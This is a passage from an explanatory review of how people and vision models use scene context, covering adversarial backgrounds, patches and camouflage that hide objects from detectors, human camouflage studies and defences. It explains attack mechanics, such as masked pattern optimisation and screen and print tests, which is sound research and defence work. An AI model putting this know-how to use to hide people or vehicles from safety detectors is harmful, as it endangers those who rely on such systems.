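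In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) replaced one object in each scene with a generated object whose fit with the scene was high, medium or low. They told six vision-language models where the object was and asked them to name it. Average accuracy was about 80% for the original objects and about 40% for objects with a medium or low fit. Accuracy stayed at about 80% when the replacement was the same type of object, such as one laptop for another, so the image editing did not cause the drop.

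About 30 of the 40 lost points appeared when the type of object changed, even if the new object suited the scene well. Accuracy in that case was only about 50%, perhaps because the new objects were less familiar or harder to name exactly. The remaining 10 points are a better estimate of the effect of an unsuitable scene.

Adding noise gave clearer evidence. Noise on the surroundings helped the models name objects that didn't fit the scene, and more noise helped more. When moderate noise covered the object instead, the models still named about half of the original objects but almost none of those that didn't fit. They seem to have named objects typical of the scene.

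Merlo and colleagues did not test people, but they cite a 2025 experiment by Simeon Junker and Sina Zarrieß that did. Scenes influenced how both people and vision-language models described ambiguous shapes, with a larger effect on people. This is consistent with the larger human gain from context for small objects, since small objects and ambiguous shapes both provide little evidence of what they are.

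Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, kept the images the same and changed only the question. For a photograph of a baseball field with both a bat and a vehicle in it, a model might be asked whether there was a bat in the ordinary test and whether there was a vehicle in the incongruent test. The incongruent test also included questions about absent objects that suited the scene, such as a sheep in a field that contained only a cow. The score, macro F1, combines precision and recall and averages the results for "yes" and "no" questions. Four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 96 to 100 on the ordinary test but only 58 to 61 on the incongruent one, where random guessing would give about 50.

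Li and colleagues argue that visual difficulty can't explain the fall, because the images were identical. But the questions were about different objects, and a vehicle behind a baseball field may be much harder to see than the bat. The larger benchmark has the same problem, because its questions about present objects use only the smaller half of the objects in each photograph. It also has no matched ordinary questions, so the paired evidence comes from only 50 questions.

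The larger benchmark includes two detectors that find objects from text descriptions, Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, which scored 72.5, and OWLv2, which scored 72.0. Both scored lower than GPT-5 (78.6) and the best vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B (79.6), which answer in words. People checked the labels for a sample of 300 questions and found errors in 2%. This suggests that careful viewers can usually see the right answer, but it was not a timed test.

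### Are the comparisons fair?

Bomatter and colleagues consider a completely fair comparison almost impossible, because people have decades of visual experience. They recommend comparing how accurate each person or model is in unusual and normal scenes. This accounts for overall differences in skill, but not for differences in the task.

The list of permitted answers is one such difference. Kul and Wills showed the full photographs from their naming test to 398 other people for 50 milliseconds, this time with nine names to choose from. People scored 86% and CoCa scored 92%. They had been almost level in the free-naming test, where CoCa chose from 1,000 labels, so the shorter list gave the model a lead. A short list can also hide effects of context, because nobody can call a helmet a ball or a bowl if neither word is on the list.

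A more serious problem is that studies often test classifiers, which always give a label, instead of detectors. The adapted versions of YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN were given the object's location, and Eckstein and colleagues did not require detections to pass a score threshold. None of these experiments counts the objects that people and a normally operating detector miss in the same images. There is therefore good evidence that some classifiers depend more on context than people do, but not that detectors in general do.

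The table brings together the kinds of context that each observer used and the conditions in which they mattered.

| Kind of context | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Background with the object missing | A weak guide, even with two minutes per image | A good guide for a classifier trained on backgrounds, but a poor one after ordinary training |
| Type of scene | An unsuitable scene causes many errors after a brief view | It causes more errors than in people for VGG-16, CATNet and CRTNet, and fewer for Faster R-CNN when it has the correct box |
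| Surroundings of a small object | A large benefit at 200 milliseconds, which an early mask weakens | Little benefit for YOLOv3, and about half the human benefit for CATNet |
| Arrangement of the scene | Shuffling 16 pieces reduces accuracy | CATNet's accuracy falls only with 64 pieces |
| Relative size | Oversized objects are harder to name at 200 milliseconds and harder to find within a second | Three older detectors showed no loss with oversized objects, but CRTNet did |
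| Physical support | Floating objects are harder to recognise at 150 to 200 milliseconds | CRTNet also loses accuracy |
| Coherent scene around an object that is hard to see | A clear benefit | Vision-language models come close to the human benefit, but conventional classifiers do not |

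## Can an object be hidden from a detector by changing only its surroundings?

Yes, an attacker can do this if they can run the detector and control most of the object's surroundings. In one test, a detector found a bottle in every frame of a video, but in none once researchers displayed a computed pattern on a screen behind it. The effect shrinks when the pattern covers only part of the scene or when other objects surround the target, and it can disappear on detectors that weren't used to compute the pattern. The largest study presents its results as evidence that people and machines handle backgrounds very differently, but it measured only machines.

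### How the search works

An attack of this kind separates the pixels that must stay the same from those that may change. A mask M has the value 1 on every pixel of the object and 0 elsewhere, which gives:

altered image = M × original image + (1 − M) × pattern

The attacker adjusts the pattern step by step, as in any white-box attack, until the detector no longer finds the object or the object's score stops falling. The attacker can make a pattern for a single photograph or one universal pattern for thousands. Researchers then test the universal pattern on photographs that were not used to make it.

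A single background pixel has very little influence, so the attack relies on many pixels acting together. Suppose an object scores 0.80, and each of 10,000 background pixels can raise or lower the score by 0.0001. If they all push downwards, they can lower the score by up to 1.0, which is more than enough to remove the object. If each one pushes up or down at random, most of the pushes cancel, and the typical net change is only √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. (Real detectors don't simply add up the effects of pixels, but the same principle applies.)

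A random-noise control can look as odd as the computed pattern, but its effects on the detector don't consistently add together. If the noise reduces detection as much as the pattern does, computing the pattern provided no extra benefit.

### A patch in the corner

Saha and colleagues gave an early demonstration on YOLOv2, which newer versions have long since replaced. A small corner square computed separately for each photograph lowered the detector's mAP from 76.0% to 55.4%. The mAP was 76.3% with a white square, 76.2% with random noise, and 75.9% with an out-of-context patch. Putting something odd in the corner therefore did almost no harm, and the drop came from the computed pattern.

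They also computed one universal square for each class and tested it on new photographs. The average fall was about the same, from 76.9% to 56.2%, but it varied greatly between classes. Average precision fell by 50 points for aeroplanes and 46 for trains, but by only 5 for sofas and less than 1 for dining tables.

These figures don't measure how many objects disappeared. The threshold was only 0.005, so an object whose score fell from 0.90 to 0.10 would still count as detected. But average precision could fall, because the correct box might now rank below false detections elsewhere.

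On KITTI, a collection of street photographs taken from a moving car, the universal squares lowered average precision from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for pedestrians. However, the researchers added the square digitally, at the same place in every frame. They did not test a real billboard, which would move across the frame and look larger as the car approached.

### Painting a neighbouring car

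The altered surroundings can also be another object. In *CCA*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) painted one car in a simulated city centre with a computed pattern and measured how well detectors found the unpainted vehicles around it. They computed a separate pattern for each of three detectors, using 18 locations, and tested each pattern at 18 other locations from 20 camera angles. The table shows the share of test images in which the best-placed box overlapped a vehicle closely enough to count.

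| Detector | Ordinary car colours | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 63.2% | 61.8% | 60.5% |
| Mask R-CNN | 48.2% | 47.9% | 46.7% |
| FCOS | 46.3% | 46.4% | 45.4% |

The computed paint lowered detection by 1 to 3 percentage points compared with ordinary colours. On YOLOv3, a random pattern lowered it by about half as much. The remaining 1.3 points are about five of the 360 test images, and the paper gives no margins of error. All three detectors changed in the same direction, so a small real effect is plausible, but the unpainted vehicles were far from hidden.

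Hu and colleagues also reversed the search to find paint that would make the neighbouring vehicles easier to detect. They report that this paint did better than both ordinary colours and random patterns, but on YOLOv3's test images it scored 61.9%, slightly better than a random pattern but worse than ordinary paint.

### Replacing the whole background

In *Attack Anything*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024) changed much more of the image, replacing everything except the objects in COCO photographs with a universal pattern. They computed one pattern on each of 19 detectors, then tested every pattern on every detector. They also tested each detector with random noise as the background.

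The table shows the mAP of six of the 19 detectors, each tested with the pattern computed on it. The last column is the drop in mAP with noise divided by the drop with the computed pattern. For YOLOv5x, this is (0.689 − 0.593) ÷ (0.689 − 0.261) = 0.096 ÷ 0.428, or about 22%.

| Detector | Original background | Random noise | Computed pattern | Share of the drop that noise explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
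| YOLOv5x | 0.689 | 0.593 | 0.261 | 22% |
| YOLOv3 | 0.661 | 0.574 | 0.360 | 29% |
| VarifocalNet | 0.595 | 0.503 | 0.392 | 45% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.590 | 0.474 | 0.385 | 57% |
| Swin Transformer | 0.681 | 0.594 | 0.567 | 76% |
| SSD | 0.354 | 0.265 | 0.252 | 87% |

Lian and colleagues emphasise the 62% relative fall for YOLOv5x, but this was the largest fall among the 19 detectors. Noise alone lowered the scores of 18 detectors by about 9 to 12 points, and that of the smallest YOLOv5 model by only 1. The computed patterns lowered scores by a further 21 to 33 points for the six YOLO models, but by only 1 to 11 points for the other 13 detectors. For most of those 13, noise accounts for about half of the drop or more.

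The 76% for the Swin detector may be partly due to a poor search for an effective pattern. The pattern computed on a different detector, FSAF, lowered Swin's score to 0.540, further than the pattern computed on Swin did. Noise accounts for 62% of the drop from that stronger pattern. A high share therefore shows that a particular pattern added little to the effect of noise, but it is weaker evidence of how well the detector would resist a better one.

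The share also compares averages, so noise and the computed pattern may hide different objects.

### Crowded scenes

Many of the lowest scores levelled off at around 0.25, although the detector no longer found most objects in the example pictures. The researchers found that the objects still detected were mostly those among other objects, such as a phone in front of people, passengers inside a bus or things scattered over a table.

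The attack's design may explain this. The masks protect all the labelled objects, so the attack can't change most of the pixels around a passenger, which belong to the bus. In a crowded photograph, the pattern covers less of the image and lies further from many of the objects. It has less effect because nearby pixels usually influence a detection more than distant ones. The intact neighbours might also help the detector by providing familiar context. Lian and colleagues describe examples without counting them, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

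### One object in front of a screen

To test the attack outside a computer, Lian and colleagues displayed the patterns on an LED screen, placed a cola bottle in front of it and filmed the result. They report the share of video frames in which each detector found the bottle. The table again pairs each detector with the pattern computed using that detector.

| Detector | Clean background | Random noise | Computed pattern |
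|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x | 100% | 85% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | 100% | 47% | 5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 43% | 14% |
| Swin Transformer | 100% | 99% | 4% |
| FreeAnchor | 100% | 100% | 29% |
| SSD | 39% | 9% | 0% |

Noise explained most of Swin's drop in the COCO photographs, but here it had almost no effect, while the computed pattern hid the bottle almost completely. For YOLOv3, noise accounted for a larger share of the drop than it did in the photographs, more than half. A single bottle with the whole screen behind it is an easier target than a crowded photograph. The score is also different, because in each frame the bottle either passes the threshold or doesn't.

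The screen test also shows that random noise is not a neutral background. Faster R-CNN found the bottle in 99% of frames when the background was the pattern computed on SSD, a different detector, but in only 43% when it was noise. Noise also has a finer texture than the computed patterns, which are smooth. A better control would have the same colours and smoothness as the computed pattern, and could be made by cutting that pattern into pieces and rearranging them.

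Other objects in front of the screen were also easy to hide from a YOLOv5 detector. At the usual threshold of 0.25, it found each one (a person, a car, a cup and three kinds of fruit) in fewer than 5% of frames.

*Adversarial Background*, a 2025 poster by Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues from Waseda University and Mitsubishi Electric, reports that a pattern across the whole scene lowered recall for people by 43 points in simulation, or by 35 with a defence active. In a test with a monitor, the pattern prevented detection in 70% of video frames.

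### How far do these results carry?

A screen gives the attacker unusually favourable conditions. It fills the area behind the object, emits its own light and shows a pattern designed to hide the object from the detector. Outdoors, the attacker would have to control a large part of the view from wherever the camera might be, because the background behind the object changes as the camera moves.

The attacker may not have the detector either. Lian and colleagues tested YOLOv5x on the COCO photographs with the 18 patterns computed on other detectors. Its mAP was between 0.479 and 0.565, compared with 0.593 for noise and 0.261 for its own pattern. The transferred patterns lowered mAP by 3 to 11 points more than noise did, compared with 33 points for its own pattern. Results on the screen varied much more. Some patterns hid the bottle from nearly all the detectors, while others barely affected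 models of a different design. With a pattern computed on Swin and YOLOv5m together, none of the 19 detectors found the bottle in more than 12% of frames, so transfer can work well when there is only one object to hide.

In a computer simulation, changing only the background hid a car from one detector but worked poorly against nine others. Lian and colleagues rendered the rotating car against either plain grey or a background computed to fool YOLOv3. At a threshold of 0.25, YOLOv3 found the car in every frame against grey and in none against the computed background. The nine other detectors still found it in at least 80% of frames. The researchers say their backgrounds matched or beat existing patterns that cover the object itself, but for the car this is doubtful with detectors other than YOLOv3. A surface pattern called ACTIVE reduced detection by SSD to 18% of frames, while the computed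 background left it at 93%.

Printed patterns are a more realistic test than a screen. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tried to hide cars from a YOLOv3 detector that saw them from above, placing patterns either on a car's roof or on the ground around it. In digital images, a pattern around the car worked best, lowering the detector's objectness scores by up to 85.5%. When they printed the patterns and photographed real cars outdoors, the roof pattern worked better, lowering the scores by 66% to 80%. Woo and Lee attribute this to the roof pattern staying more consistently visible.

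*ALLUDE* (2026) points out that simulations can also exaggerate how well an attack works if they draw the same patch differently from one view to the next, since a printed patch has one fixed appearance. *AdvScene* (2026) proposes measuring the range of viewpoints and distances over which a fixed patch works. It considers only patches on objects, but this test would be even more useful for surroundings-only attacks, because moving the camera also changes where the pattern appears relative to the object.

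An attacker might not need a computed pattern. Detectors sometimes miss an object when it appears in an unsuitable scene, and Zlotnikov and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this. But these misses affected only a minority of objects, so the method would be unreliable for hiding a particular one.

### What does the pattern exploit?

Saha and colleagues believe their patch exploits contextual reasoning, but a large receptive field could also let the patch affect the object's score, even in a detector that has learned no contextual associations.

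Their tests of defences suggest that the attack needs both wide receptive fields and something the detector learned in training. The patch stopped working when they narrowed the receptive fields. When they kept the fields wide but trained the detector on objects pasted into unrelated photographs, the patch lowered accuracy by 5 points instead of 21. This retrained detector was also less accurate on unaltered photographs, but the patch still reduced its accuracy by a smaller proportion (8% instead of 27%).

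The ordinary detector may have learned something more general than which objects belong in which scenes. The universal patches hardly affected detection of sofas and dining tables, even though these objects are closely tied to particular rooms. The out-of-context patch had no real effect either, although it introduced something that did not belong. Lian and colleagues used the same kind of background to hide people, cars and bananas, although no single scene is unsuitable for all three.

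Detectors also learn to give low objectness scores to areas without an object. A pattern might produce an especially strong no-object response that spreads to the object through overlapping receptive fields. One result from the simulation supports this. When Lian and colleagues put their background pattern on the car's surface instead of behind it, YOLOv3 found the car in every frame. The pattern therefore worked only as a background, though this doesn't establish how it worked.

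*Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence that an attack can exploit learned associations. The researchers counted how often objects appear together in ordinary photographs and used the counts to choose false labels. To make a detector call a bird a table, for example, they also tried to make it call a second bird a chair, and sometimes to report another chair that did not exist. These attacks succeeded more often than attacks that ignored context, by over 10 percentage points on average, on detectors that the researchers had not used to compute the changes. The method alters the target object as well as its surroundings, but the results suggest that a false label is easier to produce when the neighbouring labels fit it.

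More recent detectors also use pixels outside the object, although simple changes to those pixels rarely hide it. In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) looked for the smallest set of pixels that still produced a given detection with everything else masked. In 62% of cases, the set extended beyond the object's box. They then blurred, shifted or otherwise altered only the part of the set outside the box. This removed 3.3% of YOLO detections, compared with 7.8% when they altered the part inside. For RT-DETR, a transformer detector, the figures were 0.07% and 0.10%.

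Navaratnarajah and colleagues show an example in which a detector no longer detected a cake after they blurred a few pixels outside its bounding box. The original detection had a confidence of only 0.273, so a small change could have pushed it below a common threshold. These tests used single changes without searching for the most effective ones, so the low success rates don't measure how well the detectors would resist a background computed to hide the object.

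### Is this a gap with human vision?

Lian and colleagues write that changes to the background hardly affect human recognition, and that their results confirm a significant discrepancy between human and machine vision. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2027) repeat this in the journal version, *Blind object detectors via transferable background adversarial attack*. Their experiments test detectors in photographs, in front of a screen and in simulation, but none measures how well people find the same objects. Saha and colleagues also assume that people would still recognise the objects, and Hu and colleagues did not test people either.

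The assumption that people would still see the object is probably right for the bottle, which is large, stands alone and stays in view throughout the video, giving viewers several seconds to notice it. It is less certain for the COCO photographs, which contain many small objects that people often need the surroundings to recognise. Replacing the surroundings with noise or a busy pattern removes those cues and can make outlines harder to see. People who see the photographs only briefly might therefore also miss some of the objects that detectors miss when noise replaces the background.

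The additional loss from the computed pattern is less likely to affect people, because the search adjusted that pattern to a machine. The most useful comparison is therefore between noise and the computed pattern. For YOLOv5x in the COCO photographs, the difference is 33 points. If people found objects equally well against both backgrounds, the study would have shown a real difference between human vision and that detector. For the Swin detector, the difference is only 3 points, so the same human result would reveal little about a gap between human vision and the detector in those photographs.

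## Why can camouflage fool a detector but not a person, or a person but not a detector?

A person and a detector can miss the same object for different reasons. Concealing camouflage weakens the contrast and outline that separate an object from its background, which often makes the object harder for both to find. Adversarial camouflage only has to lower a detector's score, so it can work on an object that people notice at once. Whether a pattern works therefore depends on the scene and the observer as well as the surface. Researchers have measured the effect on detectors much more thoroughly than on people, because they usually ask people to judge whether a pattern looks natural, not to find the object.

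### Hiding from the eye

*Disruptive coloration and binocular disparity* describes two camouflage strategies. One is background matching, in which an animal's brightness, colour and texture resemble those of its surroundings. This rarely hides the animal completely, because even a well-matched texture breaks off where the body ends, which can reveal the outline. An animal that moves between habitats also can't match all of them.

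In disruptive colouration, strongly contrasting patches meet the edge of the body, so the false edges inside the animal stand out more than its true outline. *Disruptive Colouration and Perceptual Grouping* explains that a predator may then see parts of the animal without recognising that they belong together. *Camouflage patterning modulates neural signatures of attention and decision-making* (Billington, Hassall and Craddock, 2024) found that people became worse at detecting and identifying objects as the objects' edges became more disrupted.

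The same markings can be disruptive on one background and conspicuous on another. *An overview of GabRat edge disruption and its new extensions* gives the example of a blue and black object on a green or a white background. Suppose that the brightness of black is 0, blue 40, green 50 and white 100. Blue and black differ by 40 inside the object. On green, the blue patches differ from the background by only 10, so the internal edges are stronger than the outline. On white, they differ from it by 60, and the outline is stronger. (The brightness values are invented.)

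Disruptive camouflage doesn't always need to match the background closely, however. In *Edge enhancement improves disruptive camouflage by emphasising false edges* (Egan, Sharman and colleagues, 2016), people searched a very large display, and patches with lighter or darker borders made targets harder to find, even on backgrounds that they did not obviously resemble. Lighting also affects camouflage. In *Shining a light on camouflage evolution*, Hancock, Cuthill and Troscianko (2026) point out that a change in the weather alters the shadows on and around an animal, so its camouflage can become better or worse without the animal moving.

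### Hiding from a detector

An adversarial pattern can fool a detector by weakening the learned features that support a detection, such as a car's textures and parts, or by adding features of something else. Only the model's responses guide the search for the pattern, so the search doesn't tend to remove the car's outline, wheels or shadow on the road, which a person can still use to recognize the car.

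*Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to fool both detectors and people, treating model attention and human attention as separate targets. For the model, Wang and colleagues computed an attention map, which estimates how much each part of the image contributes to the score for "car". They then adjusted the camouflage pattern to break up and dim the map's bright region over the car. They expected this to work on other models too, because different networks tend to respond to similar parts of a picture.

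They started from a familiar picture, such as a smiling face, and limited how much the computed changes could alter it, especially along its lines. They did not measure human attention, but reasoned that people are used to seeing decorated cars, so a painted face should arouse less suspicion than a meaningless distortion.

In simulated scenes, the pattern lowered the detection rate from 86% to 62% for Faster R-CNN and from 92% to 73% for YOLOv5. With a printed version on a toy car, the rate fell from 68% to 44% for Faster R-CNN, but only from 100% to 92% for YOLOv5.

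Wang and colleagues also surveyed 106 people online and report that 60.4% considered the pattern natural, compared with about 40% to 43% for three earlier patterns. But when asked what the object was, only 49.6% chose the correct class from a list that also included six similar classes and "I cannot tell what it is". They give no figure for an unpatterned car, so either the pattern or the similar answer choices could have caused the errors.

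### Four combinations

Later studies give examples of patterns that affect both the detector and the person, only one of them, or neither. Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, compared patterns on a car in a simulated city. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage*, coloured computer-rendered people to match a winter valley, a forest or a desert.

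| | Detector usually finds it | Detector often fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for a person** | The test car that Xie and colleagues show wrapped in a dizzying pattern | A car in CAMOU, an earlier adversarial pattern that Xie and colleagues tested |
| **Probably hard for a person** | A figure that Sun and colleagues coloured to match a winter valley | An animal in *SeamCam* whose markings break up its outline |

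The evidence that camouflage can fool a detector but not a person is strongest for the CAMOU pattern. It lowered Grounding DINO's average precision from 0.61 to 0.23, while volunteers gave it 2.4 out of 10 for naturalness, the lowest score of the nine patterns they rated, so they almost certainly noticed it. The test car is only an illustration, in which the model's label is "car" and the human response is "suspicious".

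The winter-valley figure is the least certain example. YOLOv3 still found it in 72.6% of images, but Sun and colleagues measured how much its pixel values differed from the scene's instead of testing human viewers. Eckstein and colleagues' experiment with giant toothbrushes and parking meters provides better evidence that people can miss what detectors find, but those objects were the wrong size and not camouflaged.

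The animal pictured in *SeamCam* got the maximum camouflage score, 1.0, which means the detector's boxes recovered none of it. *SeamCam* describes the picture as hard for people too, but reports no separate human result for it.

### What researchers asked people in 2026

Fang and colleagues edited photographs to fool a detector, giving a vehicle the style of either its immediate surroundings or something common in that type of scene. An aeroplane might look like the sky, for example, and a boat like water. On COCO photographs, the edits lowered Faster R-CNN's average precision from 85.6% to 15.0% when the style came from the surroundings and to 16.6% when it came from something common in the scene type. Matching the style without attacking the detector lowered it only to between 65% and 67%, so most of the drop came from the changes computed to attack the detector.

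Fang and colleagues showed people three edited versions of a photograph and asked which vehicle best matched its surroundings or a reference object. People chose the new method's version in 53.1% of cases when the vehicle imitated its immediate surroundings, and in 85.3% when it imitated something common in the scene. The closest competitor received 36.5% and 11.7%. The paper doesn't give the number of participants. More importantly, a box marked the vehicle's location, so the study could not measure whether anyone would have overlooked it.

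Xie and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to score the naturalness of camouflaged vehicles in simulated images. They then tested whether GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and text, could replace the volunteers, using four ways of prompting it. The correlation between its scores and the human scores rose from 0.60 with a plain prompt to 0.93 with step-by-step instructions and example images. The higher correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds because it covers only seven camouflage methods, and the researchers compared all four prompts on the same images.

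They next had GPT-4o score 5,000 images for naturalness, trained a smaller network to predict those scores, and used that network in the search for a new pattern. The table shows the trade-off between naturalness and the effect on detectors. The detector columns give average precision, and the last column gives GPT-4o's naturalness score.

| Pattern on the car | YOLOv8 | Grounding DINO | Naturalness |
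|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.556 | 0.606 | 5.2 |
| Matched to the background, no attack | 0.452 | 0.341 | 5.6 |
| Attack with no weight on looking natural | 0.124 | 0.040 | 3.8 |
| Balance that the researchers chose | 0.218 | 0.120 | 5.9 |
| Attack with the most weight on predicted naturalness | 0.380 | 0.236 | 6.4 |

The scores in the naturalness column are partly circular, because GPT-4o scored patterns that the search had adjusted using a network trained on GPT-4o's own scores. GPT-4o also scored an ordinary unpatterned car as less natural than the chosen pattern, so its scores are hard to accept as a measure of human suspicion.

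The volunteers' scores are a better check. The volunteers gave the chosen pattern 6.0 and the earlier pattern by Sun and colleagues 6.1, so the two looked about equally natural to them. But the chosen pattern lowered Grounding DINO's average precision to 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the earlier one.

Even an accurate naturalness score would not show whether people can find the object. One of the example images for GPT-4o, of a bus in normal purple paint, received 10 out of 10 although nobody would overlook the bus.

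### Animals that are hard for both

Natural camouflage produces much more agreement between people and models. *SeamCam* estimates how hard an animal is to find by giving a detector the name of the species and keeping up to seven candidate regions. It then tries every combination of those regions, up to 127, and takes the one that best overlaps the animal. The camouflage score is 1 minus that overlap, measured as intersection over union (IoU).

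The scores still agreed with people's judgments 77% to 80% of the time when the researchers used three other combinations of models. An earlier measure, which compares the animal's features with those of its background, agreed with people 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Similarity to the background is therefore a poor guide to how well an animal is hidden, which is another reason to distrust pixel differences as a substitute for human judgments.

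However, the size of the difference between two animals' scores had almost no correlation with how strongly people agreed about the pair (0.01), although obvious differences should have produced both a large gap and a clear majority. The participants also compared pictures with no time limit, so the study didn't measure how often they would miss an animal while searching.

In *Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 1,250 images that contained a camouflaged object and made a matching background image for each. A classifier had to decide whether each image contained an object. The researchers observed that the objects it missed were also hard for people to see, but when it reported an object in an empty background, people could easily tell that nothing was there. These observations were informal, and the researchers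 gave no counts.

The classifier's confidence fits this account. In the last set of validation results, all 10 misses were among the fifth of images where its confidence was lowest, but 9 of the 20 false reports were not. The misses may have come from weak evidence in the picture, which would limit a person too. At least some of the false reports seem to have come from evidence that the classifier misread. The numbers are small, so this explanation is tentative.

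Yang and colleagues also tested whether people could correct the classifier. Eight participants viewed one image per second while the researchers recorded their brain activity, which a second model used to decide whether they had seen a target. These decisions averaged 77% accuracy, compared with the classifier's 90%. Yet using them for the least certain 20% of images raised the combined accuracy to 93%.

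That improvement doesn't require people to be better at the task overall. On the fifth of the validation images where the classifier was least certain, it got only 24 of 45 right, little better than guessing. The brain recordings may understate what the participants saw, because the second model could interpret the signals incorrectly.

Natural camouflage probably affects both people and detectors because it removes information that either could use to find the object. An adversarial pattern can leave that information intact while disrupting how a particular model uses it, so there is less reason to expect a person to make the same mistake.

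### The same pattern in another scene

A pattern that works in one setting may fail in another, even against the same detector. In the simulated city, the pattern that Xie and colleagues chose lowered YOLOv8's average precision from 0.556 to 0.218. When they printed it, stuck it on a toy truck and photographed the truck on asphalt, YOLOv8 detected the patterned truck better than the plain one (0.838 versus 0.739). Grounding DINO's score still fell, from 0.922 to 0.802. The object, the printing and the camera had changed along with the scene, so it is unclear from this test which of them reversed the effect on YOLOv8.

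The setting also affects how much a computed pattern adds to ordinary matching colours. In the study by Sun and colleagues, YOLOv3 found the plain figures in every image. Matching colours alone lowered detection by 27 percentage points in the winter valley and 70 in the desert. The full adversarial patterns lowered it by 75 and 90 points, so the computed pattern added 48 points in the valley but only 20 in the desert. Comparing the full patterns only with the plain figures would have greatly overstated the computed pattern's effect in the desert.

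A detector may miss an unaltered object on an unsuitable background, so plain-painted objects also need testing in every scene. Fang and colleagues included this control when they moved vehicles to new locations. For each of five scene types, they placed each of two vehicles on five new backgrounds, some with different weather or seasons. Faster R-CNN's average precision was 99.5% for the unpatterned vehicles and 38.2% for the camouflaged ones, so the new backgrounds alone did not cause the drop. But the vehicles stayed within the same type of scene, and the test included no human observers.

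A person's result can change with the scene for reasons unrelated to the pattern too, since people look for objects where they expect them. The following invented detection rates show how the effects can combine:

| Observer | Plain car, street | Patterned car, street | Plain car, forest | Patterned car, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 95% | 60% | 70% | 35% |
| Person | 98% | 97% | 90% | 60% |

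The pattern lowers the detector's rate by 35 points in either place, and the forest lowers it by another 25. Someone who compared only the plain car in the street with the patterned car in the forest would see a 60-point drop and might attribute all of it to the pattern. For the person, the pattern lowers the rate by 1 point in the street and 30 in the forest. It therefore acts as adversarial camouflage in the street, but also conceals the car from people in the forest.

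### A crossed test

To separate these effects, an experiment would have to combine every pattern with every scene and show the same images to people and detectors. It would need several comparisons:

- **Plain paint.** The same object in ordinary paint, in every scene, shows how much the scene alone affects detection.
- **Rearranged pattern.** A version with the same colours in a random arrangement shows whether the computed arrangement matters.
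- **Scene only.** Each scene without the object shows how often an observer reports something that isn't there.
- **Other detectors.** Models that played no part in computing the pattern show whether its effect is specific to one detector.

People and detectors would both have to say whether the object is present and where, without being shown its location first. Each person should see a scene only once, because remembering where the object was would make it easier to find again. Some people should get a brief view and others as long as they like, since the effect of context on people depends so much on viewing time.

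The detector's threshold also needs to be chosen carefully, because it affects both misses and false reports. Researchers could set it using plain objects and empty scenes, so that the detector makes about as many false reports as people do, and then keep it fixed for all the patterns. This would let them compare the detector's misses directly with people's.

Biologists already use part of this design. For *Snake markings facilitate diverse anti-predator functions depending on habitat and viewing angle*, researchers photographed artificial snakes with different markings in several habitats and from different heights, then modelled how visible each snake would be to a red fox, which has two types of colour receptor, and to a black kite, which has four. They varied the surface, the scene and the observer together, but used models of animal vision rather than live predators.

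## Can detectors be made to rely on context more safely?

Detectors can be made to rely on context more safely to some extent. One training method nearly halved the effect of an attack that altered only the object's surroundings, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than one point. Other methods use the scene to check a detector's answers, or process the object and the scene separately before combining them. But the surroundings are often the best evidence for an object that is small, blurred or partly hidden, so a detector that ignores them will miss some objects it would otherwise have found.

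### Penalising influence from outside the box

Saha and colleagues, who attacked YOLOv2 with a patch in the corner of the image, also trained a version to resist it. They added a penalty to the training, which works in three steps:

1. For each detection, they calculate how much a small change at each location in the network's 16th layer would change the confidence score.
2. They divide each location's influence by the total, so that the shares add up to 1.
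3. They add up the shares inside the detected box and reward the network for making this sum larger.

Suppose two locations inside the box have influences of 4 and 2, and three outside have 2, 1 and 1. The total is 10, so the share inside the box is 0.6. If training halves the three outside influences, the total falls to 8 and the inside share rises to 0.75. Halving all five would leave the share at 0.6, so the network can't reduce the penalty by becoming equally less sensitive everywhere.

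The penalty doesn't completely remove the background's influence, because each value in the 16th layer already combines information from a wide area of the image. Saha and colleagues also tried applying a penalty to the image's pixels, but this worked much worse. The table compares these and other defences by mAP, with patches computed separately for each version of the detector.

| Version of YOLOv2 | Ordinary images | With the patch | Points lost to the patch |
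|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.9% | 56.2% | 21 |
| Penalty at the 16th layer | 76.1% | 64.8% | 11 |
| Penalty at the pixels | 65.8% | 49.0% | 17 |
| Training on pasted objects | 65.7% | 60.4% | 5 |
| Narrow receptive fields | 59.6% | 59.6% | 0 |
| Training on attacked images | 70.5% | 50.5% | 20 |

The best choice depends on how common attacks are. If we simply average the two scores in proportion to the number of attacked images, the penalty at the 16th layer is worth its cost once about 8% of images carry a patch. Training on pasted objects beats ordinary training only above about 73%. (mAP doesn't average exactly like this, and a missed pedestrian may matter far more than a small loss of accuracy elsewhere.)

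Training on attacked images was slow as well as ineffective. A more thorough version took almost six days and scored only 41.6% against the patch. *PBCAT* (2025), which trains detectors on patches, explains part of the difficulty. A classifier's image typically has one object, so the search has to find only one good position for the patch, but a detector's image may have many objects and require many positions.

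Saha and colleagues also tried to recognise or weaken the patch. A separate network recognised 98% of the attacked images. When they computed new patches to fool that network too, it recognised only 6%, and the patches did almost as much damage as before. Blurring the image raised mAP under attack from 56.2% to 71.5%, but patches computed to account for the blur lowered it to 53.3%. A defence that stops existing patches should therefore also be tested against patches designed to defeat it.

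### Training on objects in unusual places

In Saha and colleagues' study, training on pasted objects lowered scores on ordinary images by 11 points. Some of that drop may have come from blurred edges and from objects hidden behind the pasted ones, rather than from weaker use of context.

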